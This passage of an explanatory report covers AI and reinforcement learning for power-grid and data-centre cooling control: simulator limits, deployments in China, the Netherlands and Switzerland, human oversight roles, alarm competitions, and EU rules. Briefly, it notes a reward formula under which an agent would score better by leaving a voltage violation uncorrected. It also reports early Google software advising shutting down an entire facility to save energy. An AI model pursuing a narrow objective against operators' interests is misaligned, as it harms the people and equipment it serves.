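The largest omission is the N-1 rule. Grid2Op ends a run when consumers lose power, but it doesn't require the grid to be ready for the next failure at every step. An agent can therefore do well with arrangements that a real operator would have to reject, such as the split busbars in the example. The opponent discourages this by attacking lines, but it attacks only some lines some of the time, and an agent that happens to avoid an attack isn't penalised for the risk it took.

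The simulator also understates the cost of switching, because the score includes the cost of redispatch but not wear or the chance that a switch fails. Fuxjäger and colleagues expect smaller savings on a real grid, partly because operators would avoid switching for minor benefits.

Every competition so far has allowed only two busbars per substation. Grid2Op now supports more, but van der Sar and colleagues knew of no study that had used this option. Real substations with more busbars would have many more possible arrangements. Agents also don't have to control voltage. The simulator calculates the grid's state only once every five minutes, so it can't show what happens in the seconds after a fault.

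In most of this research, the agent controls the whole grid and has complete information about it. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) note in *MARL2Grid-TR* that control is often decentralised in practice. They worked with transmission operators to build a benchmark in which several agents control different substations and generators. Much of the research also still uses small networks. The 2026 study *Learning to Run Power Networks*, for example, tested an AlphaZero-style agent on the same 14-substation grid as the first competition.

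Real operators would also need to understand why an agent recommends an action. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) treats this as a separate challenge from performing well on benchmarks, because people have to be able to check recommendations before relying on them. Artelys says the interface between agent and operator is probably the most important unsolved problem, and that its own results still need testing on real networks and data.

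The 2023 competition in the Paris region included a small test of how well agents adapt to a new simulator. Teams trained their agents on a simple simulator, and the organisers then ran them on a more realistic one. The score of Artelys' agent fell from 66.2 to 61.7, then rose to 63.3 after retraining on a few scenarios from the new simulator, recovering about a third of the loss. The 7% initial drop is encouraging, but the second grid was still simulated and had none of the faulty measurements or missing data found in a real control room.

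## What grid operators have put in their control rooms

Several grid operators now use software that recommends changes to the grid, and a few let software make the changes. Little of this software is known to use RL. The best-documented RL agent in a control centre calculated voltage settings for a Chinese city, but its developers have not shown that any generator followed them. The Dutch operator TenneT chose search and optimisation instead of RL. The Swiss operator Swissgrid has automated a routine task with what it calls an AI tool.

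| System | Method | Advises or acts | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu voltage control, 2019 | RL | Calculates settings, with no sign that the grid followed them | Results on 7,249 recorded grid states |
| TenneT GridOptions | Search and optimisation | Advises | First version in use, no usage figures |
| Swissgrid Optimizer | "AI tool", method not stated | Acts since 2025 | Routine operation |
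| Shenzhen fault recovery, 2025 | AI, method not stated | Acts | One trial with a simulated fault |
| Xinchang local grid, 2026 | RL | Not stated | Pilot |

### Voltage control in Jiangsu

State Grid's company in Jiangsu province installed the agent in its control centre in November 2019. Geirina, the research group that shared first place in the 2019 grid competition, developed it with the company's engineers. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the software exchanged data every five minutes with the energy management system (EMS), the central program operators use to monitor and control a grid.

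The demonstration covered the city of Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations, about 100 high-voltage lines and 12 generators in five power plants. The agent read voltages and power flows and calculated one voltage setpoint for each plant. The setpoints also affect losses, because a line at a higher voltage can deliver the same power with less current and so wastes less energy as heat. The agent had to keep voltages between 97% and 107% of their nominal values, keep lines within their limits and cut losses by at least 0.5%.

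#### The reward and the training

During training, the agent proposes setpoints for a recorded grid state. The control centre's own power-flow program then calculates the resulting voltages, flows and losses. If $\Delta$ is the relative change in losses, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{O}{10} - \dfrac{W}{100} & \text{if a line or voltage is outside its limits} \\[4pt] 50 - 1000\,\Delta & \text{if losses fall} \\ -100 & \text{if losses rise by 2\% or more} \\ -1 - 50\,\Delta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

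where $O$ and $W$ measure how far lines and voltages are outside their limits. A 3.6% cut in losses earns 50 + 36 = 86 points, while a 1% rise costs 1.5. The agent can revise its setpoints, up to a maximum of 10 to 40 attempts, until it meets all its targets.

The formula gives little weight to small voltage violations. For a substation at 108% of its nominal 220 kilovolts, just above the limit, the penalty is about half a point if the formula uses kilovolts and almost zero if it uses fractions of the nominal voltage. If the only way to correct the violation raised losses by 2%, the agent would receive −100 for correcting it and would score better by leaving the voltage too high. Such conflicts were probably rare, since the agent corrected nearly every violation in the published results.

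The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), also gives the agent a bonus for varied behaviour. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \bigl(r_t + \alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\,|\,s_t))\bigr)\right]$$

where the entropy $H$ is higher when the policy $\pi$ spreads its choices more evenly, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. This discourages the agent from settling on the first setpoints that work. The agent struggled with the first 150 or so grid states and did well after that. The team ran three training processes at once and updated them twice a week.

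Each recorded grid state is a separate training exercise, so the agent doesn't learn how its settings will affect the grid an hour later. Here RL is a way to find quick, approximate answers to an optimisation problem. *Reinforcement Learning versus Optimization for Optimal Transmission Switching* (2026) sets up line switching the same way, with one decision per exercise and no weight on later rewards.

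#### Whether generators followed the commands

Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the team collected 7,249 grid states. The agent found valid settings for 99.41% of them in under 20 milliseconds each, and the calculated losses fell by 3.64% on average. In 1,019 of the states, at least one voltage was outside its limits. The agent fully corrected 1,014 of these and improved the other five. The saving is small compared with the power delivered. A grid that loses 2% of its power in the lines, for example, would save about 0.07% of the total.

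The test method also makes the agent's performance on unfamiliar states hard to judge. The team made two extra copies of the data, shuffled them, and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. If it shuffled all three copies together, about 96% of the test entries also appeared in the training set. The 99.41% figure may come from a separate real-time run, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

Several details suggest that generators did not follow these commands. Diao and colleagues call the results numerical simulations, and the savings are the power-flow program's calculations, not meter readings. In their patent's example system, the software shows users the command and its expected effect (*Multi-Objective Real-Time Power Flow Control Method Using Soft Actor-Critic*, 2022). The 2020 paper also mentions a separate pilot of closed-loop AI voltage control, then under way, that would switch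 capacitors and reactors, devices that raise or lower voltage, in one small zone. The developers do not appear to have published its outcome.

This fits the plan that Shi and Wang (2019) presented in *Grid Mind* a few months before the installation. Their software would first assist operators and only later become the core of grid operation, and a supervisor would check each suggestion before anyone carried it out.

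A later paper, *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025), describes similar agents in another control centre in East China. In one test, the agent corrected every voltage violation and cut losses by about 1%. In another, it adjusted up to 150 generators to keep five busy groups of lines below 90% of their limits. It never needed more than three rounds of adjustments or changed a generator's output by more than 5%. The second test used data from January to July 2020, so the work is several years older than the paper.

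That control centre already ran conventional automatic voltage control around the clock. The researchers calculated the effect of adding the agent's commands to those of the current system, and reported better performance than existing approaches. But this doesn't show that RL was necessary, because a conventional optimiser might have achieved the same gain with the same extra adjustments. The researchers also don't say whether anyone carried out the agent's commands.

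### Other Chinese trials

RL has also produced good results on recorded data from the East China grid, which covers several provinces. In *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained agents to respond when the grid suddenly loses a large supply of power. The existing system divides the shortfall among five regions in fixed proportions, which can overload the lines between them. The agents choose new outputs for the power plants and can disconnect some customers in an emergency.

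The team trained five agents and tested each on 20,000 grid states in numerical experiments, without controlling a live grid. All five restored the balance of supply and demand every time. Two also avoided every overload, while the other three left 16, 68 and 86 cases with overloaded lines. "Safe" in the paper's title means that training limits the average number of overloaded lines, which is weaker than a guarantee for each command. A grid operator would still need a separate check to catch overloads.

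The most recent trial is on a smaller network. In June 2026, Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* reported that State Grid Zhejiang was piloting RL on Xinchang County's distribution grid, which carries power from the high-voltage network to local customers. The pilot is meant to regulate the grid better and use more renewable energy.

China Daily (2025) reported that a system in Shenzhen can detect a fault, work out a recovery plan and switch to a backup supply without waiting for an operator. In a simulated fault, it restored power in 17 seconds, 95% faster than manual operation. The report doesn't mention RL, and conventional automation can also switch to backup supplies.

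### Four questions from New England

Chen, Tang and Li name safety, robustness, scalability and data as the critical issues for RL in power systems. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested specific concerns that operators had raised. Most of the team worked at ISO New England, which runs the grid in six US states. Di Shi, the lead author, had helped develop the Jiangsu agent.

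Operators first wanted to know whether an agent would still work if the grid model it trained on was wrong. The team trained agents on models with random errors of up to 20% in the electrical properties of every line, then tested them on the correct model. The agents usually corrected the voltages in one step, though losses were sometimes higher than after training on an accurate model. The team ran this experiment only on two small test grids, with 14 and 200 nodes. Real models can also have other errors, such as showing a switch as closed when it is open.

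To address the next two concerns, which were about line outages, the team simplified a detailed model of the New England grid to about 1,200 nodes and 3,400 branches, and trained an agent on 20 selected outages of one or two elements. The agent handled these well. It then corrected the voltages in a single step in all 5,000 tests with ten new outages, which is good evidence that it hadn't just memorised answers. But a grid with 3,400 branches has about 5.8 million possible pairs of outages, and the team chose the ten partly for variety and difficulty, so the tests can't establish a failure rate for the rest.

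Finally, operators wanted as few adjustments as possible. On the 200-node grid, an agent rewarded only for good voltages moved all 17 available transformer tap changers, which adjust voltage, in 2,605 of 10,000 cases. The team added a bonus for every device left alone, and the number of adjustments fell.

The paper calls RL suitable for managing real grids, but it tested the agents only in simulation and didn't compare them with the optimisation software that operators could use instead. *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* found that a network trained to imitate good voltage-control actions outperformed earlier RL agents and took much less time to train.

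### How GridOptions searches for a daily plan

TenneT's GridOptions is a decision-support tool for part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where developers want to connect many new solar farms. Each evening, operators check whether the next day's forecast flows will overload any lines. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe how the software searches for topology actions at nine substations that would prevent those overloads. The tool doesn't use RL, though Artelys, whose agent did well in the 2023 grid competition, helped build it.

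The full process has five stages:

1. The software calculates the power flows for every permitted arrangement at each time of day, both with all equipment working and after each possible failure.
2. It keeps arrangements that stay within limits for long periods, and makes sure that each hour has several to choose from.
3. It combines them into day-long strategies, each of which specifies an arrangement for every hour.
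4. It groups similar strategies and picks 20 to 30 that differ in useful ways.
5. It recalculates these with the more accurate power-flow program that operators already use.

The first stage is feasible because TenneT limits which combinations of substation arrangements are considered. If each of the nine substations had its normal arrangement and nine alternatives, there would be a billion combinations, but only 64,234 if at most three substations could depart from normal. TenneT applies a similar limit, and removes arrangements that would cut off part of the grid after a single failure. Checking 64,234 combinations for each of 24 hours and 100 possible failures would still take more than 150 million calculations, so the software uses a fast approximation. This leaves out voltage, which is why the fifth stage is necessary.

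The third stage plans the day's sequence of grid arrangements much as a route planner finds a path. Each arrangement at each hour is a point on the map, and moving to the next hour adds a penalty that depends on line loading and switching. The best plan has the lowest total. Suppose a day has three periods. The normal arrangement loads the busiest line to 80% in the morning and evening but 110% at midday, while an alternative loads it to 90% all day. Switching to the alternative only at midday gives loadings that add up to 250, compared with 270 for using it all day, but requires two switches. If each switch adds 5 points, the midday plan is better, with a total of 260. If each adds 15, its total rises to 280, and keeping the alternative all day is better. The software repeats this calculation with many different weights so that operators can choose between plans with different trade-offs.

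#### Why this suited the operators

Viebahn and colleagues say operators can wait about an hour because they plan the evening before. This makes RL's speed much less of an advantage. The search also considers every permitted arrangement in its first stage, whereas a learned policy might never suggest a good one. It checks the N-1 rule directly, while the competition agents mostly learned about failures from occasional simulated attacks.

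Operators can see the loadings after each possible failure and which switches would change. An RL tool could show this too, as the prototype built on enliteAI's competition agent did. The way a tool presents its results can therefore matter as much to operators as the method it uses.

The first version in use gives operators a fixed shortlist of strategies. Each day the software runs only the accurate power-flow check on those strategies and displays the results. Searching for new strategies every day could have kept operators waiting too long, and would have given them too many unfamiliar plans to understand. Developers instead run the large search separately, discuss promising strategies with operators, and update the list perhaps once a month.

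Simple plans from the tool often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. In one example, switching two substations in the morning removed several hours of forecast overload. These are calculated results, and Viebahn and colleagues don't report how often operators used the recommendations or how much redispatch they avoided.

### From unused adviser to autopilot at Swissgrid

Swissgrid's Optimizer helps balance supply and demand. When generation or consumption differs from the plan, the operator has to activate balancing energy, which means paying power plants or large consumers to change how much they produce or use. The software forecasts the shortfall or surplus and selects the cheapest offers.

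Swissgrid's system grew out of several master's theses and began as a decision-support tool. The company says control-room staff were sceptical because they had been activating balancing energy themselves for decades. They hardly used the prototype, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid discussed the obstacles, then brought interns into the control centre to help staff use the tool more often.

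After a joint meeting, the teams decided to try full automation. Between January and May 2025 they turned the adviser into an "autopilot" that activates the energy without waiting for an operator to enter each command. Staff still review its results regularly.

The operators' doubts and the tool's inconvenience may have been separate problems. Automation removed the extra work, as it had at Google, but could not by itself show that the recommendations were good. The months of assisted use probably helped with the doubts, because staff could compare the software's choices with their own.

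Swissgrid reports no figures for the savings, forecast errors or manual interventions, and doesn't say which algorithm the Optimizer uses. The Optimizer could forecast an imbalance and choose the cheapest offers without RL, so its use is good evidence that grid operators will accept automatic control, but not that they have accepted RL.

### The picture across 13 operators

Britain's National Energy System Operator reviewed topology optimisation software in 2025 and interviewed nine transmission operators and six suppliers. Its report, *Network Topology Optimisation*, found tools partly developed or in operation at 13 transmission operators. Most of the tools support planning hours or days ahead, and a specialist team often has to run the software and advise the control room. None is fully integrated with the energy management system and other systems used for live control.

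NESO describes a handful of operators as being in early, promising stages with machine learning. It says the processes for using RL and graph neural networks, which learn from the connections in a network, are "in their infancy". According to the review, learned methods give answers very quickly once trained, but they perform poorly after changes to the grid, are hard to interpret and struggle to handle several objectives at once.

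Search is also getting much faster at some operators, which the review reports are running simplified power-flow calculations on graphics processors to test many arrangements at once. If exhaustive search becomes fast enough for a whole national grid, there will be less reason to use RL. RL could still help with full calculations that include voltage, which remain too slow to repeat for every arrangement.

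Topology software can save money without RL. One North American tool saved $100 million in congestion costs, and the review attributes such savings to basic optimisation methods. For Britain, it estimates that coordinating two or three switching actions could save a further 1 to 3% of balancing costs, or up to about £75 million a year. Academic studies have suggested savings of up to 50%, but those would require more simultaneous actions than operators could practically carry out.

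Operators remain interested in RL. France's RTE, Germany's 50Hertz and NESO's predecessor helped researchers build *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of standard tests that includes operators' own rules and safety limits. The paper found that existing RL methods still struggle with uncertainty, long-term goals and hard physical limits. NESO lists ToOp, a topology-optimisation project at the Belgian operator Elia, among the research that has shaped the field.

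Companies are also starting to develop RL products for control rooms. *Congestion relief through AI-enabled grid optimization* (Planella Fontanillas, 2026) describes an advisory prototype from the Belgian firm ML6. On the 14-substation competition grid, its agent completed 87% of four-week runs, against 65% for a search that looked one step ahead. But the runs covered only three scenarios, and van der Sar and colleagues' better-designed search completed every run on a similar grid without attacks. The agent's lead may therefore be due more to a weak search than to an advantage of RL.

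### Why RL has gone further in cooling

Risk is the obvious explanation. The Tsinghua team could start with a few cooling units in each room, but a grid operator can't confine the effects of a bad switching action in the same way, so it makes sense for operators to demand more evidence before they hand over control.

Grid operators use automatic control where they trust it, as Swissgrid and the Chinese voltage-control systems show. Risk can't fully explain why TenneT chose search rather than RL for GridOptions, because the tool only advises, and a person could have checked an RL agent's suggestions too.

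A better explanation is that grid operators already have detailed models for checking the N-1 rule, whereas the engineers at BCOOLER's chiller plants had no accurate simulator. An agent that learned from the plants' own data therefore gave those engineers something new. The Jiangsu agent learned from its control centre's power-flow program, which a search could use directly. In that setting RL mainly offers speed, which matters less when operators plan a day ahead.

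This explanation also has limits. Meta trained its cooling agent in a simulator and still put RL into routine use, while model predictive control did about as well as RL in the Indiana house. A good model gives other methods a better chance but doesn't rule out RL.

A mistake at an industrial heat-and-power plant is less dangerous than one on a national grid, which made it possible to test an RL agent on a live plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports that the agent beat the plant's rules over 90 simulated days, with operating costs of 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8. In a three-day test on the real plant, the agent did worse than the rules. Its operating costs were 8.6 cents against 8.3, and its temperature error, a measure of supply security, was 3.5°C against 1.1°C. Three days is too short for a firm verdict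 on cost, but the researchers found that the agent's performance in simulation did not fully transfer to the real plant.

Operators are likely to use RL for live grid control first in local networks, if their decisions depend on risk and the quality of their existing models. A mistake in a local network affects fewer customers, and operators' models of these networks are often less accurate. The Xinchang pilot fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence because it is a single pilot with no published results.

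## How operators approve, override and are alerted

People remain involved in all the working systems described so far, but in different ways. Engineers at the chiller plants wrote 83 limits before BCOOLER took control. TenneT's operators choose every switching action themselves, while Swissgrid's staff let the software act and review its results. Researchers have also tried to build grid agents that run alone until they need help. "Human oversight" can mean any of these four roles:

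| Role | What the person must know | Time available | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Which conditions are dangerous, including ones that have never occurred | Days or weeks | Missing, outdated or conflicting limits |
| Approving each action | What the action will do and what the alternatives are | Minutes to hours | Too much work, habitual approval |
| Supervising with a power to stop | What normal operation looks like and how to take over | Unknown in advance | Inattention, loss of skill |
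| Answering a call for help | Where the problem is and what might fix it | Often minutes | Late, vague or too frequent alarms |

### Setting limits beforehand

People who set limits can consult colleagues and check their proposals against old records. But they have to anticipate dangerous situations, which the managers at BCOOLER's sites found very hard. They may also be absent when a limit turns out to be wrong, so somebody has to review the limits whenever the equipment or its use changes.

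*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes a design for TenneT in which operators set some of the software's limits during an incident. After a sudden outage, the operator would tell the software which region to search, give it less than five minutes, and choose one of the resulting plans. A day ahead, when forecasts are less certain, the operator would compare several possible congestion patterns before committing to anything.

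This is still only a design. Staff shortages made it impractical for operators to help evaluate the mock-up, so developers and control-room experts reviewed it instead, according to *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis from the same project.

### Approving each action

Requiring approval lets an operator stop any bad action, but only if the operator has time to judge every action. An agent that acts every five minutes would need 144 approvals in a 12-hour shift. If one suggestion in 1,000 were bad, the operator would see one about every seven shifts and could easily stop checking carefully. Google's operators asked for automation partly because entering such frequent recommendations was tiring.

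GridOptions requires fewer decisions because TenneT's operators use it to plan ahead. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight of its users, who are senior operators. Each completed 11 small tasks in the control room. Four needed no help, two asked only about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often.

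Three of the operators then used the tool freely on broader tasks. They rated its usability 92 out of 100 and its workload zero. The eight operators' trust averaged 69 out of 100 on a separate questionnaire. They had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but thought AI could help with their work.

The study shows that operators can use GridOptions, but not whether they can recognise bad advice, because none of the tasks included a poor suggestion. The workload score comes from only three people, two of whom the team chose because they had done very well on the earlier tasks. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ in a more stressful situation. The trust score is also hard to interpret, since how much operators should trust the tool depends on how often it is right.

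In the free sessions, operators sometimes skipped the drawing that shows exactly which switches would change, because they already knew. Skipping it saves time when the plan is familiar, but if this became a habit, they could miss an unfamiliar action.

#### Whether alternatives and explanations help

GridOptions offers several plans, so operators have to compare them rather than simply accept or reject a single recommendation. Viebahn and colleagues expect this to reduce both blind acceptance and unjustified rejection. They did not test a version with a single recommendation, so the study can't confirm that offering alternatives had this effect.

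In an aviation experiment reported in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), 32 professional pilots had to choose where to divert a flight. The experiment compared recommendations with "continuous support", which helps pilots gather and assess information throughout the decision. Continuous support helped them think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they had both kinds of help. Grid operators might benefit in the same way, but they face different problems and often work on several at once.

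Explanations that point to the likely cause of a forecast problem could save operators at TenneT some checking. Koster observed eight operators during two half-shifts and spoke directly with four. The operators compared several systems before acting, partly because they were responsible for the result. Their forecasts ran only every one to three hours and did not explain why a problem would occur, so they searched weather, market and maintenance data for the cause. A general statement of the software's confidence probably wouldn't shorten this search, because they would still have to find the cause.

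### Supervising with a power to stop

At Google, Swissgrid and the chiller plants, the software can act without a person approving each command. Supervisors therefore have to notice abnormal behaviour themselves or rely on automatic checks to catch it. They also have to remember how to run the system without the software.

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes an "out-of-the-loop" effect, in which operators of a reliable automated system stop following it closely. When they suddenly have to intervene, they don't know what the problem is or where it started. Marot and colleagues also doubt that people can physically sustain constant vigilance, so telling operators to pay more attention is unlikely to be enough.

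Relying on software can also erode operators' skills over time. Koster reports that TenneT trains its control-room operators internally because no outside course covers the job, and that many previously worked at substations. If software took over the routine cases, new operators would get less of the practice they need for difficult ones. Regular periods of manual operation could help, though they would reduce the software's benefits. The published accounts of Google's, Meta's and Swissgrid's systems don't report how well staff can still operate without the software.

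Operators who switch off an agent also need a safe way to run the system without it. BCOOLER's plants could go back to their old rule-based control, but switching off a grid agent only stops new commands and leaves the grid in the arrangement the agent last chose. If the grid can't withstand losing another line in that arrangement, the operator still has to fix it.

### An agent that has to ask for help

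The 2021 L2RPN grid competition, which had 100 participants, tested whether agents could warn a human operator before failing. Agents had to run a 36-substation grid through 24 week-long scenarios while an opponent disconnected a line about once a day for two to eight hours. At any step, an agent could raise an alarm and identify which of three areas of the grid it predicted would cause the problem.

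Each alarm used up part of an "attention budget", which represented the operator's limited attention. If $\alpha_t$ is the budget at step $t$, then

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha_t - 1 & \text{if the agent raises an alarm} \\ \min\left(3,\; \alpha_t + \dfrac{1.5}{288}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

There are 288 steps in a day, so the budget recovers by 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget can raise three alarms in a row, but then has to wait 16 hours for the next.

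#### How the organisers scored alarms

An agent that got through the week without a blackout received 100 points for alarms. If it caused a blackout without a useful warning, it received −200. A useful warning had to come between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, and ideally 35 minutes before, to give a person time to study the problem. According to the paper, such a warning earned

$$100\left(1 - \frac{|L - 35|}{25}\right) \times F$$

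where $L$ is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout. $F$ is 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it named the wrong one. If there were several useful alarms, the best one counted. Alarms made up 30% of the total score, and the cost of operating the grid made up the other 70%.

Under the formula, an agent that raises an alarm 45 minutes before a blackout gets 60 points if it names the right area and 40 if it names the wrong one. An agent that raises the alarm five minutes before the blackout gets −200 because the warning is too late.

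The published results don't match this formula. An actual alarm 45 minutes ahead earned 56 points. The figures fit if the organisers' software squared the timing error and the agent named the wrong area:

$$100\left(1 - \left(\frac{10}{25}\right)^2\right) \times \frac{2}{3} = 56$$

The same correction explains the other published scores. Under it, the scoring penalises small timing errors less than the paper suggests. It also implies that eight of the nine scored warnings from the two best agents named the wrong area.

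#### What the best agents did

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a useful warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Average alarm score, calculated from the scenario results | 55 | 41 |

The winner used a neural network to predict how actions would affect line loadings, then explored sequences of up to four actions and tested the best in the simulator. It raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that would relieve an overload. The runner-up's rules reacted more quickly to overloads and disconnected lines, so it used up its budget more often. It also had a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be and could trigger one at 70% or higher. In validation tests, adding this model to the rules raised the alarm score by a few points.

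In one January scenario, the runner-up used its last alarm more than an hour before its blackout, too early to count. The winner survived that difficult period and had enough alarm budget left to give a useful warning 20 minutes before its own blackout near the end of the week. But some of the well-timed alarms were partly luck. In two other scenarios, both agents ran out of budget after an alarm at about the right time, and would probably have raised more alarms if they could.

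The winner also raised many alarms that were not followed by a blackout. At 0.63 alarms a day, it would have raised roughly 80 over the competition, but it caused only eight blackouts. Some of the alarms may have marked real dangers that it then avoided, but an operator would still have had to investigate about ten alarms for every blackout.

Most of the missed warnings came from attacks in which the opponent disconnected an important line and the grid collapsed within about ten minutes. To warn in time, the agent would have had to detect beforehand that the grid could not survive such an attack.

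Marot and colleagues tested this idea on 24 month-long scenarios. Their simple alarm rule checked for an overload while a line was out. A better version also simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack.

| Agent that operates the grid | Useful warnings, simple rule | Useful warnings, better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Searches for corrective actions | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

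Both agents failed in every scenario, but the do-nothing agent's failures were easier to predict. Overloads that the other agent could fix triggered unnecessary alarms, which wasted budget. That agent's eventual failures also had more complicated causes. A more capable agent may therefore need a better alarm system, even if it needs help less often.

#### Whether simulated attention resembles real attention

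No operators took part in the competition, and the attention budget is a crude substitute for them. Every alarm uses the same amount of the budget, whether it is correct or false and whether it comes on a quiet night or during a crisis. Koster found that TenneT's operators concentrated entirely on the immediate problem during congestion, sometimes watching only the main display of line loadings. They therefore had the least attention to spare when an agent would be most likely to raise an alarm.

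The competition also did not let anyone respond to the agent's warnings, so the results can't show whether a person could have prevented a blackout with 35 minutes' notice.

An incident during Koster's visit shows what such a person might have to work out. The forecast had shown no problem, but part of the grid reached 110% of its limit and then 120%. The operator tested two ways to reroute the power, but neither was enough. Redispatch would have taken too long, so the operator isolated part of the grid. This removed the overload but temporarily left the grid unable to meet the N-1 rule. Two producers then agreed to cut their output by a total of at least 50 megawatts.

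The cause was a power plant generating 70 megawatts when its declared output was zero. An alarm naming the right area would have added little to what the overload display already showed. Seeing the difference between the plant's declared and actual output would have helped the operator much more.

The competition is still useful for comparing agents because it measures whether they can detect situations they can't handle, without constantly raising alarms. An agent that can't do this in a simulator is unlikely to do so in a control room. But the budget and the 35-minute target are assumptions that researchers would need to test with real operators.

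### What AI4REALNET is adding

AI4REALNET, a European research project with a budget of about €4 million, is developing such tests for power grids, railways and air traffic control. Its partners include RTE, TenneT and enliteAI. The project's official progress report, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, lists 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios developed by September 2025. These include ways to measure operators' workload and trust, but the report gives no results from operators.

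The project studies three arrangements: full human control with AI assistance, joint learning by people and AI, and autonomous AI under human supervision. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-Abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) places GridOptions in the first category. TenneT's operator study therefore provides little evidence about how people would supervise an autonomous agent.

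The project has also continued the work on alarms. Bessa's *AINETUS* presents open-source software that includes RL agents and a module that predicts when an agent will fail. According to Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, one intended use is to alert the operator when data problems prevent the AI from working fully on its own. This could be easier than predicting a blackout, because software can detect a missing measurement directly.

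### What laws and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in electricity supply or in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, which can include data centres. According to the Act's introduction, such components directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function.

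These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems in use before the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on its advice. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. For critical infrastructure, it doesn't require a person to approve every action, so automatic control can comply.

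*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) suggests that AI in power grids needs human oversight because grids are critical infrastructure. The Act is narrower, since the duty depends on what a particular system does. A tool that only summarises grid studies, for example, might not be a safety component. For the systems described so far, the likely position is as follows:

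| System | Would the high-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|
| RL agent that switches lines on an EU grid | Probably, if its job is to prevent overloads |
| TenneT's GridOptions | Unclear, because it only advises and some conventional optimisation doesn't count as AI under the Act |
| AI cooling in a large EU data centre | Unclear, because its purpose is to save energy but a failure could overheat servers |
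| AI heating or cooling in an ordinary home or office | Probably not |
| Swissgrid's Optimizer and the Jiangsu agent | Generally not, because operators use them outside the EU |

Data-centre cooling is the hardest to classify under the Act. An operator could argue that separate local limits and the fallback controller protect the servers, while the AI only reduces energy use. That argument would be weaker if the AI controlled fans and valves directly, as in the Tsinghua system. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the 2026 amendment also clarified the Act's scope, so companies should check borderline cases against the new text.

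In North America, the reliability body NERC sets binding standards for operating the high-voltage grid. These standards require certified operators in real-time control positions and an assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes. Using AI does not remove these duties. NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, which is non-binding guidance.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. It advises operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, maintain staff's manual skills, and make sure a plant can keep running safely if the AI fails. The guidance is voluntary, but it covers more of these systems than the AI Act's high-risk rules do, because operational technology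 includes building controls as well as power grids.

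## What went wrong, and how it was caught

Failures can come from the objective, the sensors, the communications, the learned model, the simulator or a deliberate attack. Automatic checks are good at catching sudden failures, such as a lost connection or a temperature above its limit. People found most other failures by comparing the controller's behaviour with an independent reference, such as a second thermometer or an engineer's knowledge of chillers.

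| Part that failed | Example | How it came to light | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Early Google software reportedly advised a shutdown | Engineers read the advice | They adjusted the software |
| Sensor | Two thermometers in a chiller plant differed by 2°F | Their readings disagreed | The agent compensated with a higher setpoint |
| Communications | Data services failed in the Indiana house | The controller stopped | Repairs took up to two days |
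| Learned model | BCOOLER's early networks ignored proposed commands | Engineers varied the commands in tests | They changed the inputs and training data |
| Simulator | A simulated grid could not survive the loss of one line | Researchers analysed 39,635 failed runs | They proposed letting agents cut demand |
| Attack | Programs disconnected lines or altered an agent's inputs | Researchers staged the attacks | One team trained its agent against the attacker |

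### An objective that left out the servers

In 2018 the trade news site CIO Dive reported, without naming a source, that Google's first efficiency algorithms recommended that engineers "shut down the entire facility" to save energy. If the story is right, this was only a recommendation, because people still entered every change by hand. The engineers then refined the software.

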